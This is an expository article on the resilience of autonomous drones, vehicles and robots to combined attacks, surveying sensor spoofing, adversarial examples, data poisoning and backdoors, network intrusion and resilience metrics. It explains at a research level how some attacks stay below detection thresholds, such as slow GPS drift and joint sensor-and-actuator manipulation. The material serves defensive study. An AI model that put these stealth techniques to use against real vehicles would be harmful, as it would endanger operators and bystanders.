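# Making autonomous systems resilient to several kinds of attack at once

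## Autonomous systems, the attacks on them, and what resilience means

An autonomous system, such as a delivery drone, self-driving car or warehouse robot, senses its surroundings, decides what to do and does it with little or no human control. These systems depend on sensors that outsiders can interfere with using radio signals or light, and increasingly on models trained on data that outsiders may have supplied. Researchers have attacked most of these parts, usually one at a time. Those who study resilience look for ways to keep such a system doing its job during an attack, perhaps more slowly or less well. This is much harder when the attacker combines several methods.

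### The loop inside a delivery drone

In a drone that carries medicine to a rural clinic, for example, the control loop starts with sensing. An aircraft that runs ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot, has accelerometers, gyroscopes, magnetometers, a barometer and a satellite-navigation receiver, according to *Reverse Engineering and Control-Aware Security Analysis of the ArduPilot UAV Framework* (2025). Many drones also have a camera and a lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses.

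No sensor gives the drone's position exactly, so the next step is state estimation: software combines the readings into one estimate of position, speed and orientation. This is sensor fusion, and the usual tool for it is the extended Kalman filter. The filter first predicts the drone's next state from a model of how the drone moves. It then corrects the prediction with each reading:

$$\hat{x} = \hat{x}^- + K\,(z - h(\hat{x}^-))$$

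Here $\hat{x}^-$ is the prediction, $z$ is the reading, $h$ converts a state into the reading the sensor should give, and $K$ sets how much one reading shifts the estimate. The difference in the bracket is the residual. PX4, another open-source autopilot, turns the residual into a test ratio and ignores the reading if the ratio exceeds 1. *GPS Spoofing Attacks on AI-based Navigation Systems with Obstacle Avoidance in UAV* (2025) explains that a long run of ignored readings counts as a sign of spoofing or of a broken sensor.

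Perception identifies what surrounds the drone, typically with neural networks that find objects in camera images or lidar scans. Planning uses the drone's position and these objects to choose a path. In some designs, a learned policy, a rule that maps observations to actions, does this job. Control turns the path into motor commands. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 121 papers on sensor attacks against cars, ground robots and drones, reports that PX4's stabilising controllers run at 400 cycles a second. A false gyroscope reading can therefore reach the motors within milliseconds. In learning, the slow part of the loop, the operator collects images and flight logs, retrains the models and loads them onto the fleet.

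### Where the attacks enter

Sensor spoofing means feeding a sensor a false signal that it accepts as real. *Reverse Engineering and Control-Aware Security Analysis of the ArduPilot UAV Framework* models a spoofed satellite reading as $z = h(x) + a + v$, where $h(x)$ is the true value, $a$ is the attacker's addition and $v$ is ordinary noise. When the filter uses this reading, each update shifts the estimate by $Ka$. A large $a$ pushes the test ratio over its limit, but a small one may not, and the estimate then drifts. In simulations for *Black-box Stealthy GPS Attacks on Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2024), a quadcopter flying a square ended 10 m from its intended endpoint while its fused position estimate still followed the planned route. Over 5,000 runs, two standard anomaly detectors raised alarms about as often as they do without an attack.

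Other sensors are also vulnerable. Sound at the right frequency makes a gyroscope register motion that never happened, and light projected under a drone can give its downward-facing camera false landmarks, which make the drone drift at low altitude or indoors.

An evasion attack alters an input at the time of use so that a trained model misreads it. The altered input is called an adversarial example. The sensor may be working perfectly, as when a camera accurately records a sticker on a sign but the model misreads the sign. Neupane, Mitra and colleagues (2023), in *Security Considerations in AI-Robotics*, describe a 2020 demonstration in which a subtly altered speed-limit sign made Tesla cars speed up by 50 miles per hour. An equivalent attack on the medicine drone would use a rooftop pattern that its model mistakes for a landing pad.

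Data poisoning changes training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) distinguishes untargeted poisoning, which lowers performance in general, from targeted poisoning, which makes the model misclassify specific inputs, and from backdoors. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Test flights are unlikely to reveal a backdoor because the drone flies normally without the trigger. Zhang and colleagues' survey includes a case in which poisoned data planted a backdoor in a lidar object detector.

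An attacker who breaks into the onboard network bypasses the sensors and models. In 2015 a remote attack on a moving Jeep Cherokee led Fiat Chrysler to recall 1.4 million vehicles. Neupane and colleagues trace the weakness to missing code signing, the cryptographic check that new firmware comes from the manufacturer. Without it, an intruder could reprogram a gateway chip and send commands to the steering and brakes. *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies* (2025) reports that researchers have tested a monitor of drone flight software using malware that alters the controller's data.

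A drone can also be attacked through its teammates. A fleet without a central coordinator often works by consensus, in which each drone exchanges values with its neighbours and updates its own until all agree. One of the main examples in *Grand Challenges in Resilience* (Bagchi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2019) is a medical-delivery fleet. The paper points out that consensus depends on every agent sending its own state value and following the common update rule. The fleet can keep working after losing a drone or a radio link, but a single compromised drone that keeps transmitting false values can corrupt the whole network through its neighbours.

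### Several attacks at once

A combined attack uses two or more kinds of attack against one system, at the same time or in sequence. It is easy to confuse with a one-of-several threat, where the attacker may choose any one kind from a list but uses only one at a time. Let $L$ be the performance that the system loses, and let $a_i$ be an attack of kind $i$, with "no attack" always among the choices. The worst cases are

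$$\text{one of several: } \max_i \max_{a_i} L(a_i) \qquad \text{combined: } \max_{a_1,\dots,a_k} L(a_1,\dots,a_k)$$

The maximum loss from combined attacks is never smaller than the maximum from any single attack, because the attacker can always choose to use only one, and it can be much larger. Testing a defence against each attack separately therefore does not bound the combined loss. A claim of protection against "multiple attacks" could mean protection against each attack separately or against several at once.

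The combined harm depends on how the attacks interact. Sometimes their effects add up. If an attacker shifts two readings by $a_1$ and $a_2$, a linear filter's estimate moves by $K_1a_1 + K_2a_2$, as long as both readings pass the test for outliers. Zhang and colleagues sketch a case in which a false satellite signal and a sound-induced inertial error contribute to the same position error. They tested only the effects of that error. When they shifted the vehicle's own position by less than a metre in recorded driving data, the prediction software forecast that another car would accelerate towards it. It is still unknown whether two spoofed sensors could produce that particular shift on a real road. *Zonotope-Based Active Exposure of Stealthy Deception Attacks in Sensor-Fusion Systems* (2026) does simulate a two-sensor attack, in which a drone receives false satellite and lidar readings at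 the same time.

Other attacks reinforce each other. *TPatch* (Zhu, Ji and colleagues, 2024) uses a printed roadside patch that has no effect on most passing cars. The attacker aims sound at a car's motion sensors, which disrupts the camera's image stabilisation and blurs the picture. Only under that blur does the patch fool the object detector, making it miss a real object or report a stop sign that does not exist. Testing the patch alone would therefore have revealed very little. In outdoor tests with a real vehicle, the best success rates over 150 consecutive frames were 100% for hiding an object and 86.4% for creating one. The detectors were of an older generation, but newer work also coordinates two signals, this time against systems with more than one sensor. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) simulates camera and lidar attacks that place the same phantom object in the same spot, so each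 false reading confirms the other.

An attack can also weaken the defence against a different attack. Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2020), in *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?*, studied image classifiers that come with a certificate, a proof that the output cannot change under any alteration within a stated limit. Training for the certificate also reduced the effect of ordinary poisoning. On one standard image set, poison that cut a normally trained model's accuracy on the target class from 92.7% to 0.4% barely affected a model trained on noisy images. The researchers then designed poison to attack the certificate, and the average certified limit for the target class shrank by more than 30%. The proof was still valid, but it ruled out fewer evasion attacks. These experiments used small image sets. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using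 Mixed-Integer Programming* has since proposed a way to certify the training procedure as well.

### Robustness, fault tolerance, resilience

Robustness is keeping performance nearly unchanged under a stated disturbance, such as wind up to a given speed. A robustness claim covers only that disturbance. Fault tolerance is the ability to keep working after a part fails, usually because there is a spare. For example, Amazon's older delivery drone, the MK27, had a lidar and two metal switches underneath that closed on touchdown, and its software confirmed a landing if two of the three sensors agreed, according to an unnamed source in Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025).

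Resilience means limiting the loss of performance under attack and recovering from it. Performance here means functionality, the rate at which the system accomplishes its mission at a given moment. For the medicine drone, that might be deliveries per hour. Several formulas turn the rise and fall of functionality into a score. Graceful degradation means losing performance in proportion to the severity of the attack instead of failing suddenly. Flying's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* reports that Amazon designed the newer MK30 to respond to multiple failures by switching to vertical flight, scanning for a clear spot and landing there. This gives up the delivery to avoid a crash.

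Others distinguish resilience from robustness differently. Prorok, Malencia and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Robustness*, reserve "resilience" for robot teams that reorganise, adapt or grow in response to disturbances nobody modelled, and call it robustness when the structure stays the same. Alexis (2020), in *Towards a Science of Resilient Robotic Autonomy*, treats robustness as one ingredient of resilience, along with redundancy and resourcefulness. This looser definition suits attacks better, because a drone that drops one spoofed sensor and flies on has limited the damage, which is what its operator cares about, even though it has hardly reorganised itself.

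Prorok and colleagues also warn, drawing on control theory, that making a system more robust in one respect can make it more fragile in another. In a simple feedback loop, reducing the error over one range of frequencies increases it over another.

### Why an attacker is not a random fault

The case for redundancy is that independent failures rarely coincide. If each of three sensors fails independently with probability $p$, a two-out-of-three vote goes wrong with probability $3p^2 - 2p^3$, which is about three in a million when $p = 0.001$.

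The calculation assumes that the failures are independent, but an attacker has every reason to make them dependent. One counterfeit satellite signal can reach every receiver on the aircraft, so three receivers may give the same wrong answer. Comparing the signals from different satellites within a single receiver may not help either. *GNSS Spoofing Detection* describes an attack in which the errors on all channels are consistent with one false position, so a simple consistency check does not detect it. If the first failure makes the second nearly certain, the probability of both is close to $p$ rather than $p^2$. The attacker also chooses the moment and the target. Prorok and colleagues note that even the best-designed complex networks tolerate random component failures but remain "remarkably fragile" to targeted attacks.

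Accidents can have a shared cause too. The Star's *Amazon removed backup landing sensors before drone crashes* (2025) reports that in December 2024 two Amazon drones at an Oregon test range cut power to their propellers in light rain, four minutes apart, at 217 and 183 feet. According to Unmanned Airspace's *Amazon responds to media as NTSB releases findings from Oregon drone crashes*, the US accident investigator, the NTSB, blamed faulty lidar readings, which the rain made worse, and a software change that had made the sensors more sensitive. Both drones were MK30s, which lack the landing switches of the old system. Amazon called the reporting "misleading" and rejected the assumption that the old system would have prevented the crashes. Whether or not it would have, two aircraft failed from one cause (a common-mode failure), and attackers look for shared weaknesses of this kind.

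### Resilience by design and by reaction

After a 2019 workshop at Purdue University, Bagchi and colleagues divided the countermeasures by when they act. Resilience by design is work done before deployment to make a system withstand a large set of quantifiable perturbations. This work includes testing and verifying learned models, choosing algorithms that tolerate bad data, and specifying exactly what the software must do. Resilience by reaction happens at runtime, when the system responds, reconfigures or recovers. The perturbations include natural failures and unexpected inputs as well as attacks.

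Fitting the medicine drone with several inertial sensors that have different resonant frequencies is an example of design, because one tone is then less likely to disturb them all. Dropping a suspect satellite signal in flight and handing over to a simpler fallback controller are examples of reaction. The two overlap, as Bagchi and colleagues acknowledge, because someone has to design the reaction in advance.

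Each has a characteristic weakness. Most defences against adversarial examples, they observe, fit one model and one known attack, and offer little assurance if the attacker changes strategy even slightly. This makes them weak against an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs around it. Reaction covers some of what the designers missed, but it needs a trigger, and the simulated quadcopter above went 10 m off course with its alarms at their normal rate. Bagchi and colleagues considered none of the solutions they surveyed fully mature, and listed multiple simultaneous perturbations, coordinated or not, among the problems that still needed work.

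### What each kind of evidence can show

A proof covers only the attacks that fit its assumptions, but it covers all of those, including ones nobody has invented yet. *Secure Safety Filter* (2025) aims to guarantee the safety of robots under severe sensor spoofing. How reliable such a guarantee is for a particular drone depends on how closely the drone matches the mathematical model.

Experiments on trained models show how real learned components behave, and researchers can repeat them with few resources, but they show less about how an attack affects the whole vehicle. Of the 59 attacks on object detection or localisation that Zhang and colleagues tabulated, the original researchers had evaluated only 4 under sensor fusion. These experiments can overstate an attack's effect on the vehicle, because the surrounding software may limit when the vulnerable model is used. Apollo, Baidu's driving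 system, uses a predictor with a known vulnerability only when an object is close and the road has no clear lane markings. The experiments can also understate the effect, because tracking and prediction sometimes amplify a small detection error.

In a simulation, the system's actions affect what it senses next, so an error can grow into a crash. The test can be repeated thousands of times without physical damage, but it doesn't show whether the attack would work in the physical world. *Cross-Modal Phantom*, for example, inserts the effects of its lasers digitally, so it tests what happens if the spoofing succeeds.

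Physical tests address that gap, but only for the hardware and conditions tested. Published figures may be best cases, like the 100% for the triggered patch. Hardware also changes, and newer lidars are harder to spoof because they randomise the timing of their pulses.

Field records show what happened to real systems and the consequences. They have no control group, and the parties may dispute the cause, as Amazon did. They are also a poor guide to how often attacks occur, since an attack that keeps the alarm rate normal may go unrecorded.

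## How resilience is measured

The usual measurement starts with accomplishment, $\mathcal{A}(t)$, which is how much of its mission a system has completed by time $t$. For the medicine drone, this could be the number of packages delivered since the morning. Functionality is the derivative of accomplishment:

$$F(t) = \frac{d\mathcal{A}}{dt}$$

A drone that normally makes six deliveries an hour has a normal functionality, $F_N$, of six per hour. Its resilience over a mission of length $T$ is its average functionality divided by the normal value:

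$$R = \frac{1}{F_N T}\int_0^T F(t)\,dt = \frac{\mathcal{A}(T)}{F_N T}$$

A score of 1 means the attack didn't reduce the drone's deliveries, and 0.8 means the drone made four-fifths of its normal deliveries. On a graph, $R$ is the area under the functionality curve divided by the area under the normal curve, so engineers often call it the area-under-the-curve measure. Ligo, Kott and Linkov point out in *How to Measure Cyber Resilience of an Autonomous Agent* (2021) that the area includes the effect of every attack during the mission. The measure therefore suits combined attacks, although it doesn't show which attack did the damage.

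The main alternative is to ask experts. In one widely cited scheme, they rate how well a system can prepare for, absorb, recover from and adapt to an attack, separately for its physical, informational, cognitive and social sides. The sixteen ratings can expose gaps in a design, but it takes an experiment to determine whether a new defence has made a vehicle more or less resilient.

### The Army model

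A score of 0.8 could come from a weak attack on a poorly defended vehicle or a strong attack on a well-defended one. Kott, Weisman and Vandekerckhove (2023), in *Mathematical Modeling of Cyber Resilience*, tried to separate the two. Their model, developed at the US Army Research Laboratory, concerns a supply vehicle with malware on its internal network and nobody outside to help:

$$\frac{dF}{dt} = (F_N - F)\,B - F\,M$$

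The attack's impact, $M$, is the fraction of the remaining functionality it destroys per unit of time, and the defence's impact, $B$, is the fraction of the missing functionality it restores in the same time. $B$ covers everything in the vehicle that resists or repairs damage, including physical features such as a large cooling system, which is slow to overheat even if malware falsifies the temperature readings.

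If $M$ and $B$ stay constant, functionality settles at a level $F_\infty$ where destruction and repair balance. Setting $dF/dt$ to zero gives $(F_N - F_\infty)B = F_\infty M$, and therefore

$$F_\infty = F_N\,\frac{B}{M+B}, \qquad \frac{F_N - F_\infty}{F_N} = \frac{M}{M+B}$$

The right-hand formula is the lasting loss as a share of normal functionality. The divisor in the 2023 paper is $F_\infty$, which appears to be a misprint because dividing by $F_\infty$ would give $M/B$.

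On the way to the steady state, functionality follows

$$F(t) = F_\infty + \bigl(F(0) - F_\infty\bigr)\,e^{-(M+B)t}$$

A continuing attack always leaves some loss of functionality, however good the defence, because $F_\infty$ equals $F_N$ only when $M$ is zero. The system can recover fully only by ending the attack's influence, for example by ignoring the spoofed sensor or reinstalling the infected software. With no defence, even a weak attack eventually brings functionality to zero.

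### Two drones with the same score

Suppose that normal functionality is 1 and the mission lasts 100 minutes. Drone A works normally for 20 minutes. An attack with $M = 0.2$ per minute then runs until minute 30, and no defence responds. Functionality falls to $e^{-0.2 \times 10} = e^{-2} \approx 0.135$. At minute 30 the attack stops and recovery begins at $B = 0.1$ per minute. The area under the curve is 20 before the attack, 4.32 during it and 61.36 afterwards:

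$$R = \frac{20 + 4.32 + 61.36}{100} \approx 0.857$$

If the same defence had also worked during the attack, functionality would have fallen only to 0.37, and resilience would have been 0.891.

Drone B drops to 0.821 at minute 20 and stays there for the rest of the mission. Its area is $20 + 80 \times 0.821$, so it also scores 0.857. An operator would hardly consider the two equal, because drone B is a little slow for most of the mission, while drone A loses almost nine-tenths of its functionality. If drone A needs half its functionality to stay in the air, it crashes three and a half minutes into the attack and never makes the recovery that the calculation assumes.

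The score also depends on the time window it covers. Over a 200-minute mission with the same single attack, drone A scores 0.928 and drone B 0.839, because A recovers and B never does. *Resilience Analysis Through Automated Stage Identification and Quantitative Assessment* (Strzoda, Grochla and Muñoz-Carpena, 2026) uses a version of the ratio that covers only the period from the disruption to full restoration. If restoration means 95% of normal, drone A reaches it at minute 58.5 and scores 0.64. All of these scores correctly describe the same event, so a resilience score means little unless the time window is reported with it.

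Strzoda and colleagues supplement the ratio with the depth of the loss, the time spent in the degraded state and the total area lost. They warn that if an analyst sets the start of each stage of the event by hand, the results depend on the analyst. They trained classifiers to find the stages in simulated failures of wireless networks. Recovery was the hardest stage to recognise. The best classifier's F1 score, which penalises both missed and false identifications, was 74.3% for recovery and more than 97% for the other stages. Each simulation had only one disruptive event. In a staggered combined attack, a drone may still be recovering from one attack when the next begins, and it's not obvious which stage it would then be in.

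### A testbed with real vehicle electronics

In *An Experimentation Infrastructure for Quantitative Measurements of Cyber Resilience*, Ellis, Parker and colleagues (2023) built an experiment to supply the Army model with data. They chose a hardware-in-the-loop design, in which real electronic parts exchange messages with a simulated vehicle. Attacking a real vehicle many times would have cost too much, and a bench of disconnected electronics, though cheap, couldn't show what happens to the vehicle's performance.

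The real parts were control units from PASTA, a portable car-security testbed made by Toyota. The simulated part was a six-wheeled light military vehicle, which drove over virtual roads and hills in the Unity game engine. When the simulated driver pressed the accelerator, a message went to the real control units, and their reply set the simulated engine's throttle. A program between the two parts translated the messages and could also block, alter or add to them.

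Once active, the malware made it impossible to switch off the engine's cooling fan, which uses about 50 horsepower when it runs and cuts the torque available to the wheels by about a quarter. The defence monitored the coolant temperature, waited to make sure that an abnormal reading wasn't momentary, and then reinstalled the fan controller's software, which took the controller offline for 20 seconds. PASTA has no fan controller, so Ellis and colleagues simulated one in software, along with the effects of the malware.

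The attack reduced the area under the fuel-efficiency curve, compared with an undisturbed drive, by 10.76% when it was launched 283 seconds into an 800-second drive and by 11.42% when it was launched at 619 seconds. Both figures cover only the interval in which the attacked and undisturbed curves differ, so the loss over the whole drive was smaller.

They then fitted the Army model to the data. $M$ was 0.008 in both runs, and $B$ was 0.048 and 0.046. The values should be similar across runs if they describe the attack and the defence rather than the attack's timing, but these were only two runs of one attack. The paper also gives no units for $M$ and $B$. If they are rates per second, functionality would have fallen to about 0.45 before recovery began, which is hard to reconcile with a loss of about 11% in a run that ended 131 seconds after the damage appeared. The fitted values may be useful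 for comparing runs, but they are doubtful as a measure of how far the vehicle's performance fell.

Different pairs of attack and defence can produce nearly the same dip and recovery, which limits what anyone can learn about a defence by fitting a model to a single curve. In *Piecewise Linear and Stochastic Models for the Analysis of Cyber Resilience*, Weisman, Kott and Vandekerckhove (2023) generated artificial data from known values, including a starting attack strength of 0.25 and a starting defence strength of 0.3. Their fitting procedure returned 0.31 and 0.54, and put the rate at which the attack fades at 0.52 instead of 0.007, yet the fitted curve matched the data well. Running two attacks at once would add more unknowns but still produce only one curve, so each attack needs its own runs.

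### What counts as performance

Fuel efficiency was a convenient variable for the testbed, but the vehicle's mission was to deliver supplies. The simulated driver tried to hold a target speed of 40 or 60 km/h, so a score based on distance covered might have shown much less damage from the same attack. The opposite attack, which keeps the fan off, would probably have improved fuel efficiency until the engine overheated, so an evaluator who watched only fuel efficiency would have judged the vehicle healthy for most of the attack.

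Ligo and colleagues argue for measuring resilience by mission accomplishment rather than technical performance. They describe a simulated military system in which one attack cut technical performance by 50% without much effect on mission measures such as the number of flights flown. They concede that mission accomplishment is harder to measure, because the links between a component and the mission are often indirect. A component's importance can also change during the mission. For example, a delivery drone can do without its downward-facing camera for most of a flight but needs it for the last thirty seconds.

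Ellis and colleagues propose combining the scores for a mission's objectives into a single score, using a weighted root-mean-square. With two equally weighted objectives, a vehicle that keeps full performance on one and none on the other scores 0.707, slightly higher than the 0.7 for a vehicle that keeps 70% on both. That ranking is wrong if the lost objective is avoiding pedestrians. Safety variables are better reported separately, each with its own limit, because arriving on time does not make up for a collision.

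### Recovery cost, stability and stress capacity

Success rates have a similar weakness to averages, since they measure whether a robot finished but not how. *Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* (August 2026) compares ten methods for controlling household robots, most of which use a language model to plan. The researchers disturbed the robots as they carried out 400 simulated tasks, such as finding an object and moving it to another room.

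Recovery cost is the extra work between the step $t_d$ at which the robot departs from normal progress and the step $t_r$ at which it returns:

$$C_{\text{rec}} = \frac{1}{W}\sum_{t=t_d}^{t_r} \frac{\Delta\tau_t}{\tau^*_t}\; g_t$$

Here $W$ is the work that would normally have remained, and $\Delta\tau_t/\tau^*_t$ is the time a step took relative to its normal time. The term $g_t$ is the excess effort, which combines extra planning, extra movement and any added risk or lost progress. Stability, $\beta$, is the largest change in how erratically the robot behaves per unit of disturbance, so lower values are better. Stress capacity, $\lambda^*$, is the highest severity, on a scale from 0 to 1, at which the robot still meets minimum standards for progress, recovery, stability and safety.

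| Method | Success rate | Recovery cost | Stability $\beta$ | Stress capacity $\lambda^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexion | 56.3% | 57.3 | 0.299 | 0.66 |
| CoPAL | 55.8% | 11.9 | 0.302 | 0.85 |
| InnerMono | 49.5% | 43.5 | 0.149 | 0.53 |
| AgentEvolver | 48.8% | 19.2 | 0.264 | 0.21 |
| ReAct | 38.5% | 6.5 | 0.239 | 0.50 |
| CycleVLA | 22.2% | 35.5 | 0.400 | 0.72 |

Reflexion and CoPAL finished almost the same share of tasks, but Reflexion's recovery cost was 4.8 times as high. For a drone with a limited battery, that difference could determine whether it returns. None of the new measures is enough on its own. ReAct had the lowest recovery cost of all ten methods but completed fewer than two in five tasks. CycleVLA tolerated fairly severe stress, by the study's standards, but failed more than three-quarters of its tasks.

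The researchers also tried to improve each property separately, but each improvement made another measure worse. A change aimed at recovery cut the recovery cost by 43% but lowered a measure of task completion from 0.887 to 0.819. Another change, intended to help the robot cope with severe stress, raised completion from 0.833 to 0.917 but nearly tripled the recovery cost. A single resilience number would hide these trade-offs.

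It is uncertain how far this applies to attacks. The disturbances were changes to the physical surroundings, the wording of instructions and the state of objects. Most were not attacks, and nobody chose them to do the most harm to a particular method. The researchers devised the severity scale themselves, and part of the score came from a language model's assessment of the robot's progress. An attacker who can influence that model's input could distort the measurement as well as the robot's behavior.

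### Deciding during the attack

*RobResilience* (Imrell, Miotto and colleagues, September 2026) turns resilience into yes-or-no tests that a robot can run continuously, so it can respond during the mission, which a score calculated afterwards doesn't allow. Before the mission, the designers mark each device as required for a task, important to it or irrelevant. During the mission, an intrusion detector supplies the set $S$ of compromised devices. The disruption is tolerable if $S$ contains no required device. The degradation is tolerable if estimated performance, $\psi(S)$, stays at or above a threshold, which is higher when a required device is in $S$. If either test fails, the robot looks for devices to repair or isolate so that both tests pass again. If it finds none, it halts.

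The framework leaves open how to estimate performance. Imrell and colleagues use

$$\psi(S) = e^{-(\alpha_{\text{crit}}\,k_{\text{crit}} + \alpha_{\text{base}}\,k_{\text{base}})}$$

where $k_{\text{crit}}$ and $k_{\text{base}}$ count the compromised devices that are required and not required, and the two $\alpha$ values set the penalty for each. They tried the tests in eight scenarios with a simulated PR2, a wheeled robot with two arms. In some of these the robot had to drive to a goal while an attack disabled its arms. With $\alpha_{\text{base}} = 0.2$, losing one arm gives a performance of 0.82, which is above the threshold of 0.72. Losing both gives 0.67, and the robot halted. When it was able to restore the left arm, the estimate went back above the threshold and the robot finished its task.

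So the robot can tolerate either compromise alone but not both together, which separate tests would miss. But the 0.67 comes from the formula. Imrell and colleagues didn't measure how well the robot drove, and a robot with two dead arms may still drive well. The formula also multiplies performance by a fixed factor for each lost device, so it cannot represent attacks that reinforce each other, such as the sound signal and the printed patch described earlier.

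Imrell and colleagues set the detection thresholds to zero, which guaranteed that every attacked device entered $S$ immediately. The paper's text and tables are inconsistent about some parameters and about whether the robot finished its task in one scenario. The experiment shows that the software mostly follows its definitions. It is still unknown whether the thresholds separate safe from dangerous conditions on a real robot, and the researchers list realistic thresholds as the most immediate task for future work.

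### Measures in units of time

Control engineers often prefer to measure resilience in seconds, which avoids some of these arguments about scoring.

The longest tolerable denial of service is how long a system can do without a signal or service that an attacker has blocked. A drone that loses satellite navigation can estimate its position from its accelerometers for a while. If they have a constant error $b$, the position error grows as $\tfrac{1}{2}bt^2$, so the drone reaches an error of $d$ after

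$$t = \sqrt{\frac{2d}{b}}$$

With $b = 0.05$ m/s² and a permitted error of 10 metres, the drone can manage without the satellite signal for 20 seconds, ignoring all other sources of error. If the attacker also uses sound to raise the accelerometer error to 0.2 m/s², the time available for a response halves to 10 seconds. The same sound attack might have done little harm while the drone still had the satellite signal to correct the error.

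The time until a safety limit is broken can be measured for any attack, including one that falsifies a signal instead of blocking it. Comparing this time with the speed of the defence shows whether the defence is fast enough. In the Army testbed, about 100 seconds passed between the first visible damage and the start of recovery. That delay was acceptable for a truck whose fan was wasting energy, but it would be much too long for a drone that has only 10 or 20 seconds before it breaks a safety limit.

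Settling time is how long functionality takes to return to a band around normal and stay there. Drone A reaches 95% of normal 28.5 minutes after the attack ends, and drone B never does. If the safety limit is half of normal functionality, drone A falls below it after 3.5 minutes and drone B never does. Drone A therefore does better on settling time and drone B on the safety limit, although their averages are equal. The safety limit matters more to an operator flying over people, while settling time matters more to one who needs the aircraft back in service soon.

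Time also suits combined attacks because the effects of jamming, spoofing and a compromised controller can all be measured in seconds lost before functionality reaches the limit, even when the attacks have nothing in common. But somebody must choose the limit, and if functionality is falling slowly, a small change in the limit can greatly change the result.

### Averages against an attacker who chooses

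An average over test runs is a good estimate of real losses only if the tests resemble what will happen. For example, a 20-second attack might make a drone lose 5% of its mission if it comes during cruise and the whole mission if it comes during landing, which takes up a tenth of the flight. Attacks at random moments would then cause an average loss of 14.5%, but an adaptive attacker would wait for the landing and cause a loss of 100%. More random tests would make the estimate of 14.5% more precise, but it still wouldn't predict the loss from an adaptive attacker.

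The same goes for averages over repeated runs. In a random version of Kott and colleagues' model, the attack and the defence succeed only some of the time. Weisman and colleagues averaged 10,000 runs of this version and found that, after the first five seconds, the result stayed within 0.01 of the smooth model. That's a useful check on the mathematics, but an operator flies one mission at a time, and an average can hide a small share of crashes.

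A worst-case measure deals with this directly. Anand, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems*, review measures of the form

$$I = \max_{a}\; J(a) \quad \text{subject to no alarm}$$

where $a$ is the attack signal and $J$ is the damage, such as the largest tracking error. The usual assumption is that the attacker knows the whole system, including the alarm threshold. Their introductory example is a network of seven water tanks, in which the alarm watches tank 1 and the operator cares about tank 6. An attack on the pumps pushes tank 6 far from its proper level while the reading from tank 1 stays below the threshold. A related measure takes all the states that an undetected attacker could reach and finds how close they come to the edge of the safe region.

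These measures account for attacks that nobody has tried, but they require an accurate mathematical model, and most of the methods in the review apply to linear systems. Sometimes the maximum is infinite, which reveals a serious weakness but doesn't help rank two designs that both have it. The time window is also a problem here, since Anand and colleagues report that no general guidelines exist for how long it should be.

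For combined attacks, the most important limitation is an assumption described as common in this literature, that the attacker can manipulate the sensors or the actuators but not both. This simplifies the analysis but excludes one of the most dangerous combinations. An attacker who controls both and knows the system exactly can disturb the vehicle and subtract the visible effects from the sensor readings, which makes the attack provably undetectable. A worst case calculated under the usual assumption therefore covers only attacks on one or the other, and can greatly understate what a combined attack would do.

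### No common scale for attack strength

Ligo and colleagues also object that the area measure mixes up the resilience of the system with the strength of the attack. The same vehicle scores lower after a longer or more intense attack. They suggest plotting functionality against the attacker's cumulative effort instead of time, so that an evaluator can compare two systems after equal effort. They leave open how to define the measure when the attacker has made no effort.

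Measuring resilience by the attacker's effort could work for one kind of attack, but a combined attack needs a unit of effort that covers all its parts, and no such unit exists. The strength of a spoofing attack might be measured in signal power or in metres of false drift per second. For data poisoning, the measure is usually the share of training examples that the attacker can change. For evasion it is usually the size of the alteration, and for intrusion the number of compromised components. A certificate also states its limit in one of these units. There is no principled way to convert between them, for example to calculate how many altered pixels are equivalent to changing 1% of the training data.

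Attacks could be compared by the money or working hours they require, but these fall quickly once someone publishes a tool for the attack. Attacks could also be compared by the number of components an attacker must control. Anand and colleagues describe a model power network in which an attacker needed to control 2 components to attack the most exposed generator undetected, and 6 to attack the least exposed. They treat a low count as a sign that an attack is more likely. The count works best when the components are alike. On a drone, it would give equal weight to an encrypted radio link and a camera that anyone can shine a light at.

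### How to report a combined attack

The strengths of different kinds of attack can't be converted into one another, so a report on a combined attack should give a budget for each kind in its own unit. For example, it might allow a satellite spoofer to shift the position by up to 1 metre per second and a printed pattern to cover up to 1 square metre of ground. It should then give results for no attack, for each attack alone at its budget, and for all of them together at the same budgets. The evaluators should design the joint attack from scratch, because the printed pattern that works best against a steady camera may be useless against a shaken one. The report should also state what the attacker knew about the defence and, if the attacks can happen in sequence, their order and the delay between them.

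The table below gives an invented example based on the Army model. The attack lasts 10 minutes of a 100-minute mission, and recovery proceeds at $B = 0.1$ once it ends. Spoofing has $M = 0.15$ and the pattern has $M = 0.05$. If the two don't affect each other, their rates add up to 0.2, the rate for the attack on drone A. In the last row, they reinforce each other and the joint rate is 0.4.

| Condition | Lowest functionality | Resilience | Minutes below half of normal | Minutes from end of attack to 95% |
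|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 | 0 |
| Spoofing alone | 0.223 | 0.874 | 9.8 | 27.4 |
| Pattern alone | 0.607 | 0.939 | 0 | 20.6 |
| Together, no interaction | 0.135 | 0.857 | 12.0 | 28.5 |
| Together, reinforcing | 0.018 | 0.826 | 15.0 | 29.8 |

The reinforcement barely changes the resilience score. Doubling the joint attack rate lowers it from 0.857 to 0.826, because the drone had already lost most of its functionality. But the lowest functionality falls by a factor of more than seven. This is why it helps to publish the depth of the fall, the time beyond a safety limit and the settling time alongside the average, and preferably the whole curve.

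In this model, with no defence active during the attack, the right baseline for detecting an interaction is the product of the fractions of functionality that survive each attack alone, $0.223 \times 0.607 = 0.135$. A result well below the product suggests that the attacks reinforce each other. Adding the separate losses gives the wrong baseline. In the table, the mission loss is 0.126 from spoofing alone and 0.061 from the pattern alone, a total of 0.187. Without any interaction, the loss from both together is only 0.143, because the second attack has less functionality left to destroy. A reader who expected the sum would wrongly conclude that the attacks interfered with each other. The product rule is only as good as the model behind it, so evaluators should state which baseline they used and publish the separate results so that others can apply a different one.

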